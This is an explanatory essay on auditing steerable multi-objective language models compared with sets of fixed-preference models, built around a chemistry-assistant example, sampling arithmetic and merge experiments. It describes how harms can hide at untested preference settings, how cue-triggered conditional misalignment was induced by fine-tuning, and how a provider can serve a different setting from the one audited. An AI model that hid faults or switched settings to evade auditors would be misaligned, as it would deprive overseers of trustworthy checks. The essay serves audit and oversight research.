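# Does one steerable model hide more than a set of fixed-preference models?

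## What is compared: one conditioned model and a set of fixed models

Multi-objective alignment means training language models to meet goals that can conflict. Developers want a model to be helpful and to avoid doing harm, but the most helpful reply is not always the safest one, and customers disagree about the right balance. To serve them all, a developer can train a separate model for each balance, or train one model with a control that shifts the balance while the model is in use. Auditors, who check whether a model stays within stated limits, must then examine either several models with one balance each or a single model with many. Whether the single model hides more from them depends on what each arrangement contains and on what "hide" means.

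### Objectives, rewards and weights

Suppose a company sells a chemistry assistant to schools and to industrial cleaning firms, and a user asks which cleaning products give off dangerous gas when mixed. A full answer could help a cleaner avoid an accident, but it could also help a teenager cause one. The school would prefer a cautious reply, and the cleaning firm would prefer a complete one. The two *objectives* are helpfulness and harmlessness.

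Training toward an objective requires a numerical score, usually from a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one the higher score. The developer then trains the assistant to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Two objectives require two reward models, and their scores often conflict. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes helpfulness and harmlessness as anti-correlated on a standard dataset of assistant conversations.

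To combine the scores, the developer chooses a *preference vector*, or weighting, w = (w₁, …, w_N). Its entries are non-negative and sum to one, and each says how much one objective counts. The weighted reward is then

r_w(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_N r_N(x, y).

In an example with invented numbers, the full answer about cleaning products scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, while a polite refusal scores 0.2 and 1.0. With weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness, the full answer's total is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 and the refusal's is 0.04 + 0.80 = 0.84, so training favors the refusal. With the weights swapped, the full answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.36. The switch comes at a helpfulness weight of about 0.46, where a small increase in the weight is enough to change the better response from the refusal to the full answer.

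An *endpoint* puts all the weight on one objective, and an *intermediate setting* divides it among several. The *Pareto front* is the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Ideally, changing the weights would move the assistant smoothly along that front.

A model's behavior may not match the weights it was trained with. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, trained agents on a toy task in which a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood, using nine weightings from 0.1/0.9 to 0.9/0.1. Maximizing the weighted reward led to solutions in which one activity dominated, instead of a mix that followed the weights. Differences in scale can also distort the weighting. If harmlessness scores vary ten times as much as helpfulness scores, harmlessness has more influence on training even when the two are weighted equally. Karouzos and Aletras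 (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, standardize each reward before weighting it for this reason. Because "0.8 harmlessness" is a training weight, an auditor can't infer the assistant's behavior from it without measurements at that setting.

### Three arrangements

In a *fixed set*, the developer picks a finite list of weightings and trains one model for each. Karouzos and Aletras built sets like this for comparison, with five specialists at weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the first of two objectives. The specialists take no preference as input, so a user who wants a different balance has to switch models. In steps of 0.1, two objectives have 11 possible weightings, three have 66 and four have 286. Coarser steps would shorten the list, but Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rewarded soups*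 that a small change in preference can change the best solution a good deal, which is an argument for small steps.

A *conditioned model* takes the weighting as an input alongside the prompt. In the usual notation it is π(y | x, w), the probability of response y given prompt x and weighting w. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, train one by drawing a fresh prompt and a fresh random weighting at every step. The model writes a response under that weighting, the same weighting scores the response, and the score updates the model. Over many steps the training visits weightings from all over the range, and the developer never has to keep a shelf of separate models. (How well this works at a given setting, and what it costs, is a matter for the experiments on intermediate settings.)

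The *merged family* starts out as a fixed set and then stops being one. Rame and colleagues train one model per reward, all from the same pre-trained starting point, and then average their parameters, the long lists of numbers that determine what each model does:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + w_N θ_N.

For the chemistry assistant at 0.8 harmlessness, every parameter is 0.8 times its value in the harmless model plus 0.2 times its value in the helpful one. Averaging two neural networks does not obviously produce a working network. Rame and colleagues' condition for success is that, on each reward, the averaged model scores at least as well as the same weighted average of the original models' scores. They found that this held across a variety of tasks when the models started from the same pre-trained model, and they note that it fails for networks trained from scratch.

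Merging also works on neighboring models in a larger set. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness at weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1. To reach an untrained weight of 0.3, they could average the parameters of the 0.2 and 0.4 models equally. Their alternative was to serve the nearest trained model, which keeps the set finite. They acknowledge that averaging never evaluates the training objective at 0.3, so the merged model isn't guaranteed to behave like one trained there. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, mix predictions instead of parameters. They run the separate models side by side and combine their predictions for each next word, which also turns a handful of models into a continuous range.

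For an auditor, the number of model files is a poor guide to the number of behaviors. Two stored models are a fixed set until someone averages them. Averaging them in different proportions produces a continuum of models, and the auditor has seen only the endpoints.

A merged family and a conditioned model can be very similar. Wang and colleagues use essentially the same averaging formula inside their conditioned model, but they train the ingredients together, under weightings drawn from the whole range. Rame and colleagues train each ingredient alone and average afterwards. As a result, intermediate settings have usually had some training at or near them in a conditioned model, but none in a merged family.

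### How the setting gets into a conditioned model

The simplest way to condition a model is to write the preference weights in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues put a short prefix before the user's text that names each objective and gives its weight. This needs only one set of parameters, but it puts the weights in the same input as ordinary text, and Wang and colleagues note that results can be sensitive to how the prompt encodes them. An auditor who tests only one way of writing the weights may therefore get results that don't apply to others.

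*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also uses the prompt, but puts target scores in it. During training, the method attaches to each example the scores its response received, so the model learns, for example, what a response with high helpfulness and middling harmlessness looks like. In use, a formula converts the user's weights into target scores. In the version the paper adopts for simplicity, an objective with at least an equal share of the weight gets the highest score seen in training as its target, and any other objective gets a proportionally lower one. With weights of 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, the harmlessness target is the maximum and the helpfulness target is 40% of the way up its range.

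Because of that translation, a model may be able to receive more settings than its menu offers, which matters for audits. Some objective always has at least an equal share, so the formula always sets at least one target to its maximum. Anyone who can write the targets directly can instead request a response that is both unhelpful and harmful. That request isn't meaningless to the model, because its training data included poor responses labeled with their low scores.

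The remaining route bypasses the prompt. Karouzos and Aletras leave the base model untouched and add one small bundle of extra parameters, an adapter, per objective. The weighting sets how much of each adapter goes into the mix:

W(w) = W₀ + c(w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂),

where W₀ is a block of the base model's parameters, each product BA is one adapter's change to it, and c is a constant. Every weighting produces a slightly different network. Wang and colleagues can combine the two approaches, mixing parameters and writing the weights in the prompt as well.

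*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same method, but its setting is a level of risk sensitivity rather than a weighting of objectives. Liu and colleagues add a small network that sets the weighting based on each prompt, so the user doesn't have to choose it. An auditor who can only send prompts to such a system sees the model's behavior only at the settings the network selects.

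### Three senses of "hide"

Suppose the chemistry assistant behaves well at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, but gives reckless advice at 0.3. An auditor who tested only the first six weights would miss this fault, which is at an *untested setting*. A conditioned model or a merged family can have such a fault, but a fixed set with models at the same six weights can't, because it has no model at 0.3.

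A fault can also appear only when the prompt contains a certain *cue*. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. A remark about being bored on a fishing trip brought the figure to 8.7%. These models had no preference input, so each member of a fixed set could have the same kind of fault. In a conditioned model, the setting could also serve as the cue. Conditional misbehavior is bad behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain cue or setting.

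In the remaining sense, the test is sound, but the provider serves a *different setting from the audited one*, possibly on purpose. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a platform that shows the auditor one model and later switches to another, which only has to repeat every answer the auditor has on record. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also covers accidental substitution and includes a fine-tuned variant of the advertised model among the possible substitutes.

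Honest providers also depart from the audited setup. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that they change the randomness of word choice, repetition penalties and the default instructions placed before the user's text, usually without documenting the changes. Even one model developer's own service applied a repetition penalty. These changes can affect fixed models too, but a conditioned model makes switching preferences easier to do and harder to notice, because a provider can move the helpfulness weight from 0.2 to 0.6 without replacing any file. A checksum on the stored model would miss that change, though it would catch a swap between two models in a fixed set.

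### What a fair comparison holds equal

For a fair comparison, the conditioned model and the set of fixed models should offer about the same range of behavior. A conditioned model that covers every balance from pure caution to pure helpfulness is obviously harder to check than one fixed model at the midpoint, but it also does much more. The range has to be measured, because a control can have very little effect. On one base model, Karouzos and Aletras found that sweeping the weights moved the average helpfulness score by 1.93 points with their adapters and by 0.30 with weights written in the prompt. The prompted model is probably easier to audit because it barely responds to changes in the weights.

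The total *testing budget* should be the same for the conditioned model and the fixed set. If each model in a six-model set gets a full audit and the conditioned model gets only one, the fixed set receives six times as much testing. With a total of 12,000 test prompts, each of the six fixed models gets 2,000, while a conditioned model tested at 101 settings gets about 119 per setting. Godinot and colleagues describe two ways to compare auditing methods that also apply here. An auditor can fix the guarantee and count the queries each side needs, or fix the number of queries and compare the guarantees. They prefer to fix the number of queries because real auditors usually agree on a limit with the platform beforehand.

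The auditor's *access* to the conditioned model and the fixed models should also match. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and study outputs, from gray-box access, which exposes some of the model's internals, and white-box access, which exposes more, including the parameters. It separately defines outside-the-box access, which covers material such as source code and training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines three access levels that also depend on how much information the auditor receives, from minimal to comprehensive. For a conditioned model, access also depends on whether the auditor knows which settings exist and whether the auditor can choose among them. An auditor who can query all six fixed models but can query the conditioned model only at its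 default setting does not have equal access to both.

The difference between a conditioned model and a set of fixed models depends partly on which settings the company allows. Gupta and colleagues round each objective's weight to one decimal place during training, which leaves eleven settings for two objectives. If the company allows only those eleven, an auditor can test each one as though it were a separate model, so no available setting has to go untested. The conditioned model is then much like a set of eleven fixed models.

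A conditioned model restricted to eleven settings is still not quite a fixed set. The block only filters the model's input, so the model will still answer if a weight of 0.37 gets past it. All eleven settings also depend on the same parameters, so a developer who retrains the model to repair one setting may change them all. In a fixed set, the audits of the other ten models remain valid after one is repaired.

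## What tests at some settings prove about the others

An auditor can test every model in a fixed set, but a conditioned model with a continuous range has infinitely many settings, so the auditor has to infer from the tested settings how the model behaves at the others. *Coverage* is the part of the range of settings and prompts that the tests support conclusions about. It depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what the auditor assumes about the model.

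### The price of a grid

Suppose the chemistry assistant, set to 0.8 harmlessness and 0.2 helpfulness, gives a harmful reply to a randomly drawn prompt with probability h. The chance that n such prompts all get harmless replies is (1 − h)ⁿ. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, this first falls below 5% at n = 2,995. An auditor who tests 2,995 prompts and sees no harmful replies can therefore rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 or more at that setting with 95% confidence. This assumes that the prompts resemble real use and that the auditor recognizes harmful replies.

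A grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 settings for two objectives and 1,001 for five. The total number of prompts depends on how the auditor uses the results. If the auditor approves the whole range only when every setting tests clean, 2,995 prompts per setting are enough. A setting over the limit has at most a 5% chance of testing clean, so a range that contains one has at most a 5% chance of being approved.

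Approving settings one by one is riskier. If all eleven had a harm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, each would have a 5% chance of passing, and the chance of at least one passing would be 43%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of settings. With eleven settings, the limit for each is about 0.45%, which requires 5,391 clean prompts per setting.

| Objectives | Settings in steps of 0.1 | Prompts to approve the whole range at once | Prompts to approve settings one by one |
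|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 32,945 | 59,301 |
| 3 | 66 | 197,670 | 474,012 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 2,997,995 | 9,909,900 |

A test that allows no harmful replies can reject an assistant that is well within the limit. An assistant with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of giving no harmful replies to 2,995 prompts at one setting, but less than a 4% chance of doing so at all eleven. A workable test has to allow a few harmful replies, and it then needs more prompts than the table shows.

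Testing eleven fixed models takes as many prompts as testing eleven settings of a conditioned model. But after 32,945 clean prompts, an auditor has tested every model in the fixed set and only eleven settings in the conditioned model's continuous range.

### Random settings and small regions

An auditor who tests weights in steps of 0.1 will miss a fault that occurs only between those steps, such as reckless advice at helpfulness weights from 0.32 to 0.38, no matter how many prompts they send. The risk of missing a fault is greatest when the auditor tests the same weights that the developer used in training. If the developer rounded the weights, as in the method of Gupta and colleagues, the model was trained on the settings the auditor tests and on none in between.

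Testing at random settings avoids this problem. If bad settings fill 1% of the range, each draw misses them with probability 0.99, and the chance of missing them n times in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. According to Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), it takes about ln(1/η)/ε draws to have probability 1 − η of finding a region that fills a share ε of the range, which gives about 300 draws for ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05.

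The figure of 299 holds for any number of objectives, but a fault of a given size fills a smaller share of the range as objectives are added. Suppose the bad region is a copy of the whole range at one-tenth scale. With two objectives, the range is a line, the copy fills 10% of it, and 29 random settings have a 95% chance of hitting it. With three objectives, the range is a triangle, the copy fills 1% of it, and the same chance requires 299 settings. With five objectives, the copy fills 0.01% of the range, and the same chance requires 29,956 settings.

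Even a test at a bad setting can miss the harm. If bad settings fill 1% of the range and the assistant gives a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 1,000 there, a random prompt at a random setting produces harm once in 100,000 tries. Ruling out a harm rate that high with 95% confidence takes 299,572 clean tries. The auditor has the best chance of finding such a fault by drawing a new setting for every prompt, because many prompts at one bad setting would often find the same fault again. But one clean prompt is almost no evidence that its setting is safe.

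### A guarantee about outcomes

Similar counting can also show which outcomes a control is able to produce. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat a generative model as a control system, with inputs that a user can vary and an output that an analyst can measure. For the chemistry assistant, the input could be a random preference setting and the measurement a harmlessness score between 0 and 1. The analyst divides the scale into N bins and picks a small probability p. Bins that random inputs reach with a probability below p count as negligible. The theorem gives the number of samples m needed to hit all the other bins with probability at least 1 − δ:

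m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)).

The proof starts with a single bin, which all m samples miss with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N bins, so the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the second term. The first term is needed because hitting N bins takes at least N samples. Dividing δ by N works like the Bonferroni correction, with bins in place of settings.

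With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 103.3, so the analyst needs 104 samples. In a check on a small language model, about 40 were enough. Finer measurement requires few extra samples, since 100 bins need only 149. Rare outcomes require many more. With 10 bins and p = 0.001, the analyst needs 5,296.

The theorem requires no assumptions about how the model works, not even smoothness. But an outcome with a probability below p can go unseen. After 104 samples, the analyst has a 35% chance of having missed an outcome that occurs 1% of the time, and a 90% chance of having missed one that occurs 0.1% of the time. These rare outcomes may be the most important ones in a safety audit.

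Cheng and colleagues also warn that the guarantee holds only for the chosen distribution of inputs, the chosen measurement and the chosen starting prompts. An auditor who samples settings evenly and measures politeness gets no guarantee about factual errors, or about a customer who uses only a small part of the range. Measuring several attributes at once can also require very many bins, so they suggest using only two, safe and unsafe. With two bins and p = 0.001, the auditor needs 3,688 samples, close to the 2,995 above.

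A second theorem in the paper estimates which outcomes a user can reach from nearly all starting prompts, by keeping only those that turn up for every prompt sampled. This is more useful to a developer who promises control over formality than to an auditor looking for harm. The auditor needs to know which outcomes can be reached from at least one prompt, and the estimate would probably miss a harm that only 5% of prompts can trigger.

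### Average and worst-case rates

The *average rate* is how often a harm occurs across all settings, and the *worst-case rate* is how often it occurs at the worst setting. The average rate is easy to check. If an auditor sends 2,995 prompts, each at its own randomly chosen setting, and none produces the harm, the average rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

If some replies are harmful and the auditor wants an estimate, Srivastava uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one. For m independent measurements between 0 and 1, the chance of an error larger than t is at most 2exp(−2mt²). An estimate within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes 18,445 measurements. The formula doesn't include the number of objectives, so the auditor needs the same number of measurements however many objectives there are.

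But the average harm rate can be low even when the rate at the worst setting is high. If a region fills a share f of the range and has a harm rate h, it adds f × h to the average. An average of 1 in 1,000 could therefore come from a harm rate of 10% over a hundredth of the range, or from harm on every prompt over a thousandth of it.

Suppose an auditor runs the 12,000 prompts from the earlier comparison and none produces a harmful response. With 2,000 prompts for each of six fixed models, the auditor can rule out harm rates above 0.15% for each model. With about 119 prompts at each of a conditioned model's 101 settings, the auditor can only rule out rates above 2.5% for each setting. Pooling all 12,000 prompts lowers the limit to 0.025%, but that limit applies only to the average across settings. A developer could truthfully report the 0.025% figure having barely tested the model's worst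 setting.

Customers also don't choose settings at random. A school that buys the chemistry assistant will probably fix one weighting and use it for every pupil. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests rarely included snow, bought by someone who lives where it always snows. For a tester who only samples at random, the paper proves that the expected error in estimating the harm rate in real use can be as large as

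(δD/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ,

and that no method of estimation avoids this. Here ε is the share of tests that fall in the bad region, δ is the share of real use that does, D is the difference in harm rate between the inside and the outside of the region, and m is the number of tests. Suppose the bad region fills 1 part in 10,000 of the range, the school's weighting lies inside it, and every reply there is harmful. After 1,000 tests the expected error can still exceed 22 percentage points.

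The bad region in that proof depends on a hidden variable inside the model, whereas a preference setting is an explicit input. An auditor who knows the school's weighting can test at exactly that setting, and 2,995 clean prompts are enough for that customer. A conditioned model is hard to check for all customers at once, but it's no harder to check than a fixed model for one customer whose setting is known and doesn't change.

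Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each query produces a given bad behavior, and find that the largest probabilities observed grow predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast risks at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The same approach might work for random pairs of prompt and setting, if bad settings are the extreme end of a trend that already shows up in the sample. It would probably fail for an isolated bad region that the sample missed, because nothing in the data would point to it.

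Averages matter in training as well as in testing. Training a conditioned model on random weightings maximizes its average weighted reward over them. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, prove a lemma about what this can do to a difficult part of the range. Divide the settings into an easy region A and a hard region B, where B has probability ε. Compare two ways the finished model could behave:

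| | Weighted reward in A | Weighted reward in B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust model | u | v |
| Average-seeking model | u + Δ | v − Δ |

Here v is no larger than u, and Δ is positive. The average-seeking model's average reward is higher by (1 − 2ε)Δ, but its lowest reward is lower by Δ. It therefore has the higher average whenever B makes up less than half of the training draws, even though it gives up reward at B. With u = 0.7, v = 0.6, Δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the average-seeking model averages 0.85 and the other model 0.69, while their lowest rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, respectively.

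The lemma assumes that both models are possible and that the developer has to choose between them. If one network could perform as well as possible at every setting, maximizing the average would not require worse performance at any of them. The lemma matters when settings compete for the same parameters, which can happen in a conditioned model. In a fixed set, the model trained for 0.3 has its own parameters and does not get worse when another model improves at 0.8. Competition for parameters is therefore one way a conditioned model can have a weak region that a fixed set would not have.

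Lee and colleagues respond by letting an adversary shift the training samples toward the settings where the current model performs worst. An auditor could search for bad settings in the same way. But both searches follow the measured reward, so neither is directed toward settings where the reward is high but the model causes harm that no reward model scores.

### What smoothness buys

The calculations so far treat neighboring settings as unrelated. Most people would expect an assistant at a weight of 0.31 to behave much as it does at 0.30, and an auditor who can rely on that gets more out of each test. Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, explains the trade. With no assumption about a function, finding its extreme value means trying every possible input. The most common assumption is a limit L on how fast the function changes, called a Lipschitz condition:

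|f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ L‖w − w′‖.

If f is the harm rate and an auditor accepts a tolerance of t, one test covers every setting within a distance of t/L.

Suppose the auditor has tested the chemistry assistant in steps of 0.1 and ruled out harm rates above 0.001 at all eleven settings. No untested setting is more than 0.05 from a tested one, so the harm rate between tested settings is at most 0.001 + 0.05L. For that bound to be no higher than 0.002, L must be at most 0.02, which means the harm rate can change by at most two percentage points between pure caution and pure helpfulness. If the rate could climb steadily from 0 to 100% over that range, L would be 1, and the same tests would only show that the rate between tested settings is at most 5.1%.

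Adding objectives greatly increases the number of tests needed. To put every setting within a given radius of a tested one, the number of tests grows roughly like (1/radius)ᵈ, where d is the number of weights that can vary freely, one fewer than the number of objectives. Halving the radius takes about twice as many tests for two objectives, four times as many for three and sixteen times as many for five. Choosing the settings at random doesn't avoid this problem. A bound in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) implies that, with 95% probability, 299 random tests put every setting within 3% of the range's width of a tested one for two objectives, within 18% for three and within 47% for five.

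In the worst case, no search method can avoid the growth in the number of tests needed as dimension increases. The proof in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* runs an arbitrary search method on a completely flat function, finds a cell that the search is likely to miss, and places a bump there. A search that misses the cell gets the same flat readings as before, so it can't detect the bump. *Every Call is Precious* (2025) restates the limit: after n tests in d dimensions, the worst-case error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d). It adds that the functions behind the limit tend to be spikes on a nearly constant background, and so have limited practical relevance. That's fair for most engineering problems but less reassuring in a safety audit, because a model with conditional misbehavior has the same shape, behaving well almost everywhere and badly at one cue.

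The auditor also needs a value for L. The steepest change measured between tested settings gives only a lower bound, because a steeper change could occur within the gaps.

There may be no finite L for a single prompt. For the earlier question about cleaning products, a full answer becomes the better response at a helpfulness weight of about 0.46. If the model always gives the better response, the probability of a full answer jumps from 0 to 1 at that weight. Over thousands of prompts that switch at different weights, the jumps can add up to a fairly smooth curve. Smoothness is therefore a more reasonable assumption for a harm rate over many different prompts than for the reply to one especially dangerous prompt.

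The jumps do follow a rule if the model actually maximizes the weighted reward. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, proves that the weights at which a given outcome is best form a convex set, which contains every point between any two of its members. If an outcome is best at 0.4 and at 0.5, it's also best at every weight in between, such as 0.43, and other outcomes can at most tie with it there. So when neighboring tests of a prompt show the same outcome, the auditor can infer the outcome between them without assuming smoothness. When they show different outcomes, a third may occur between them.

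### An output that appears at neither endpoint

Wang and colleagues give a small example of this. One prompt has three possible outputs, scored on two objectives:

- output 1 scores (1, 0);
- output 2 scores (0, 1);
- output 3 scores (0.75, 0.75).

With weight w on the first objective, the weighted rewards of outputs 1, 2 and 3 are w, 1 − w and 0.75. Output 3 is the best choice when w and 1 − w are both below 0.75, which is true for every weight between 0.25 and 0.75, or half of the range. The best model gives only output 1 at w = 1 and only output 2 at w = 0, so output 3 never appears at an endpoint.

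In the paper, the third output is a good compromise, but suppose it also does harm that neither reward model measures. For the chemistry assistant, output 1 could be a bare list of products that react with each other, and output 2 a polite refusal. Output 3 could be a friendly, careful-sounding answer that says opening a window makes any mixture safe. A helpfulness scorer may reward the detail and a harmlessness scorer may reward the tone, but neither checks whether the advice is true.

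Assume for now that training works perfectly. A fixed set with only the two endpoint models never gives the false advice, so an auditor who finds nothing wrong with it is right. Adding a model trained at 0.5 introduces the harm, and the auditor sees it the first time they test that model with this prompt. A conditioned model gives the false advice at every weight between 0.25 and 0.75, but looks as safe as the set of two if the auditor tests only the endpoints. A single test at 0.5 would expose the harm, and tests at five random settings would do so with 97% probability.

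A merged family behaves differently. Wang and colleagues note that mixing the predictions of the two endpoint models can't produce output 3, since neither model ever gives it. At w = 0.5 the mixture earns a weighted reward of 0.5, where 0.75 was available. It misses the better compromise and, in this version of the example, the harm that comes with it. Averaging the models' parameters isn't quite the same as mixing their predictions, and no theorem prevents an averaged network from producing an output that neither endpoint gives. In the paper's own test of the example, though, the averaged models missed output 3 and the conditioned model learned it.

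With a region this wide, almost any test at an intermediate weight finds the harm. But if output 3 scores (0.52, 0.52) instead, it's best only for weights between 0.48 and 0.52. Six fixed models at weights 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 never give the false advice. A conditioned model passes the same tests at those six weights but gives the false advice to every customer who asks for an even split, which is probably a popular choice. The test results are identical, but only the fixed set has been tested at every weight it can serve.

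The example leaves out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, the best model no longer puts all its probability on one output. The probability of a response y is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp((1 − α)r_w(y)/α),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, r_w(y) is its weighted reward and α is the weight on staying close to that model. If the starting model gives the three original outputs equal probability, output 3 appears this often:

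| Penalty weight α | Share of output 3 at an endpoint | Share at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 0.86% | 98% |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 56 billion | nearly 100% |

If α is 0.05, an auditor who sends the prompt 2,995 times at an endpoint should see output 3 about 26 times, and would have good reason to check other weights. If α is 0.01, the value Wang and colleagues use in most of their experiments, the auditor would learn nothing from the endpoint tests.

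The penalty also turns the jumps into slopes, but with α = 0.01 they are steep. Near w = 0.75, output 3 falls from 90% to 10% of responses as the weight changes by about 0.044. At its steepest, this change corresponds to an L of about 25, far above the 0.02 that the auditor in the earlier example needed.

In principle, an auditor could still calculate the probabilities at intermediate weights from those at the endpoints. Wang and colleagues show that, with the penalty, the logarithms of the optimal model's probabilities at an intermediate weight are a weighted average of those at the endpoints, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Output 3 is the most likely at 0.5 because both endpoint models give it some small probability, while outputs 1 and 2 are each nearly impossible for one of the two. An auditor who could read exact probabilities at both endpoints could therefore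 calculate the share of output 3 at any weight. But real models are only approximately optimal. The paper's bound on the resulting error contains the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response and the inverse of the smallest probability that either model gives. Both can be enormous when some responses are very rare at the endpoints, and those are the responses the auditor needs to know about.

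### Reward has a bound between settings, and unmeasured harm does not

Tests at some settings do limit the best weighted reward that any model could achieve at the others. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains why. A model that ignores the setting has a fixed average score on each objective, so its weighted reward plotted against the weight is a straight line. The best achievable reward at each weight is the height of the highest line there, so it forms a convex curve, which never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points.

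In the three-output example, the best reward is 1 at both endpoints. By convexity, it can't exceed 1 at w = 0.5. It can't be below 0.5 either, because output 1 earns 0.5 there. The endpoint tests therefore show that the best reward at w = 0.5 is between 0.5 and 1, and the true value is 0.75.

An unseen output can be best only where there is a gap between the two bounds, so an auditor should test where the gap is widest. Here that is 0.5, where outputs 1 and 2 tie. The test finds output 3, which ties with output 2 at 0.25 and with output 1 at 0.75. Tests at those two weights find no output that scores above 0.75, so the bounds now meet everywhere and the search is over. Five tests have covered the entire continuous range for this prompt. The same procedure finds the narrow version of output 3, since its first step is also a test at 0.5. Bachtler proves more generally that, for any number of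 objectives, a search that visits the corners of the regions where each outcome is best will find every outcome that is best somewhere.

This is much better than 299 random settings, but it relies on the model being optimal at every weight, and a trained model may not be. Convexity limits only the best achievable reward, so the reward a particular conditioned model earns can drop anywhere between two good settings. The auditor can detect some of these drops. If the responses given at 0.4 would score higher under the weights for 0.5 than the responses given at 0.5, the model is falling short at 0.5. Convexity also means that the best achievable reward is highest at an endpoint, so a developer who reports rewards only at the endpoints is reporting the most flattering settings.

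With two objectives, a similar argument applies to each measured score. At the optimum, raising the weight on harmlessness cannot lower the harmlessness score, because otherwise the model's earlier behavior would have a higher weighted total at the new weight. The harmlessness score at a weight of 0.43 therefore lies between the scores at 0.4 and 0.5. An auditor who trusts the harmlessness scorer, and trusts that training reached the optimum, can use this to bound the scores at untested weights between tested ones.

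None of this limits how often the model gives the false advice about opening a window. The frequency of that advice is 0 at both endpoints and 1 in the middle, so a straight line between the endpoints predicts no harm. If output 3 were replaced by a truthful answer with the same scores, every reward at every weight would stay the same and the harm would vanish, so an auditor can't distinguish the two models from reward measurements alone. Adding a third scorer that checks chemical facts would let the auditor see the harm at the settings tested. But if training gives that scorer no weight, its scores at two settings still don't limit the harm between them.

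## Experiments on settings between the trained weightings

Several of the theoretical bounds hold only if training reaches the optimum at every weight, and real training runs fall short of that. A model's behavior at an intermediate setting therefore has to be measured. The most direct test is to train a separate model for that setting and compare it with the model the developer would otherwise serve there.

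### Merged and nearest models against directly trained ones

Tsoi and Dönmez ran this test in September 2026. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an older model, on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset of paired answers for training the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness. Their fixed set had six models, with helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They trained five more models directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and checked how well the nearest of the six, or an equal merge of the two neighbors, could replace each of the five.

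Every model answered the prompts from 700 held-out pairs. One scoring model gave each answer a reward for helpfulness, where higher is better, and another gave it a cost for harmfulness, where lower is better. The gaps below are average distances from the directly trained model. They exclude the weight of 0.5 because the smaller set of three models includes one trained at that weight.

| Stand-in | Mean gap in reward | Mean gap in cost |
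|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Merge of two neighbors | 1.11 | 1.18 |

One step between neighboring models in the six-model set changes the reward by about 2.1 points on average and the cost by about 3.1, so a merge missed the direct model by roughly half a step in reward and somewhat less in cost. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the merge and the direct model included zero in five of ten comparisons, compared with two of ten for the nearest of the six models. Tsoi and Dönmez caution that failing to detect a difference does not show that the models are equivalent.

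The averages cover up a good deal of variation, which is easier to see in the scores themselves:

| Helpfulness weight | Reward, trained | Cost, trained | Reward, merged | Cost, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.24 | −2.37 | | |
| 0.1 | −0.22 | 2.53 | −0.90 | −0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 2.10 | | |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 5.54 | 1.41 | 4.37 |
| 0.4 | 2.42 | 5.82 | | |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 7.94 | 3.51 | 8.09 |
| 0.6 | 4.47 | 9.86 | | |
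| 0.7 | 3.54 | 10.58 | 5.09 | 10.86 |
| 0.8 | 5.80 | 11.76 | | |
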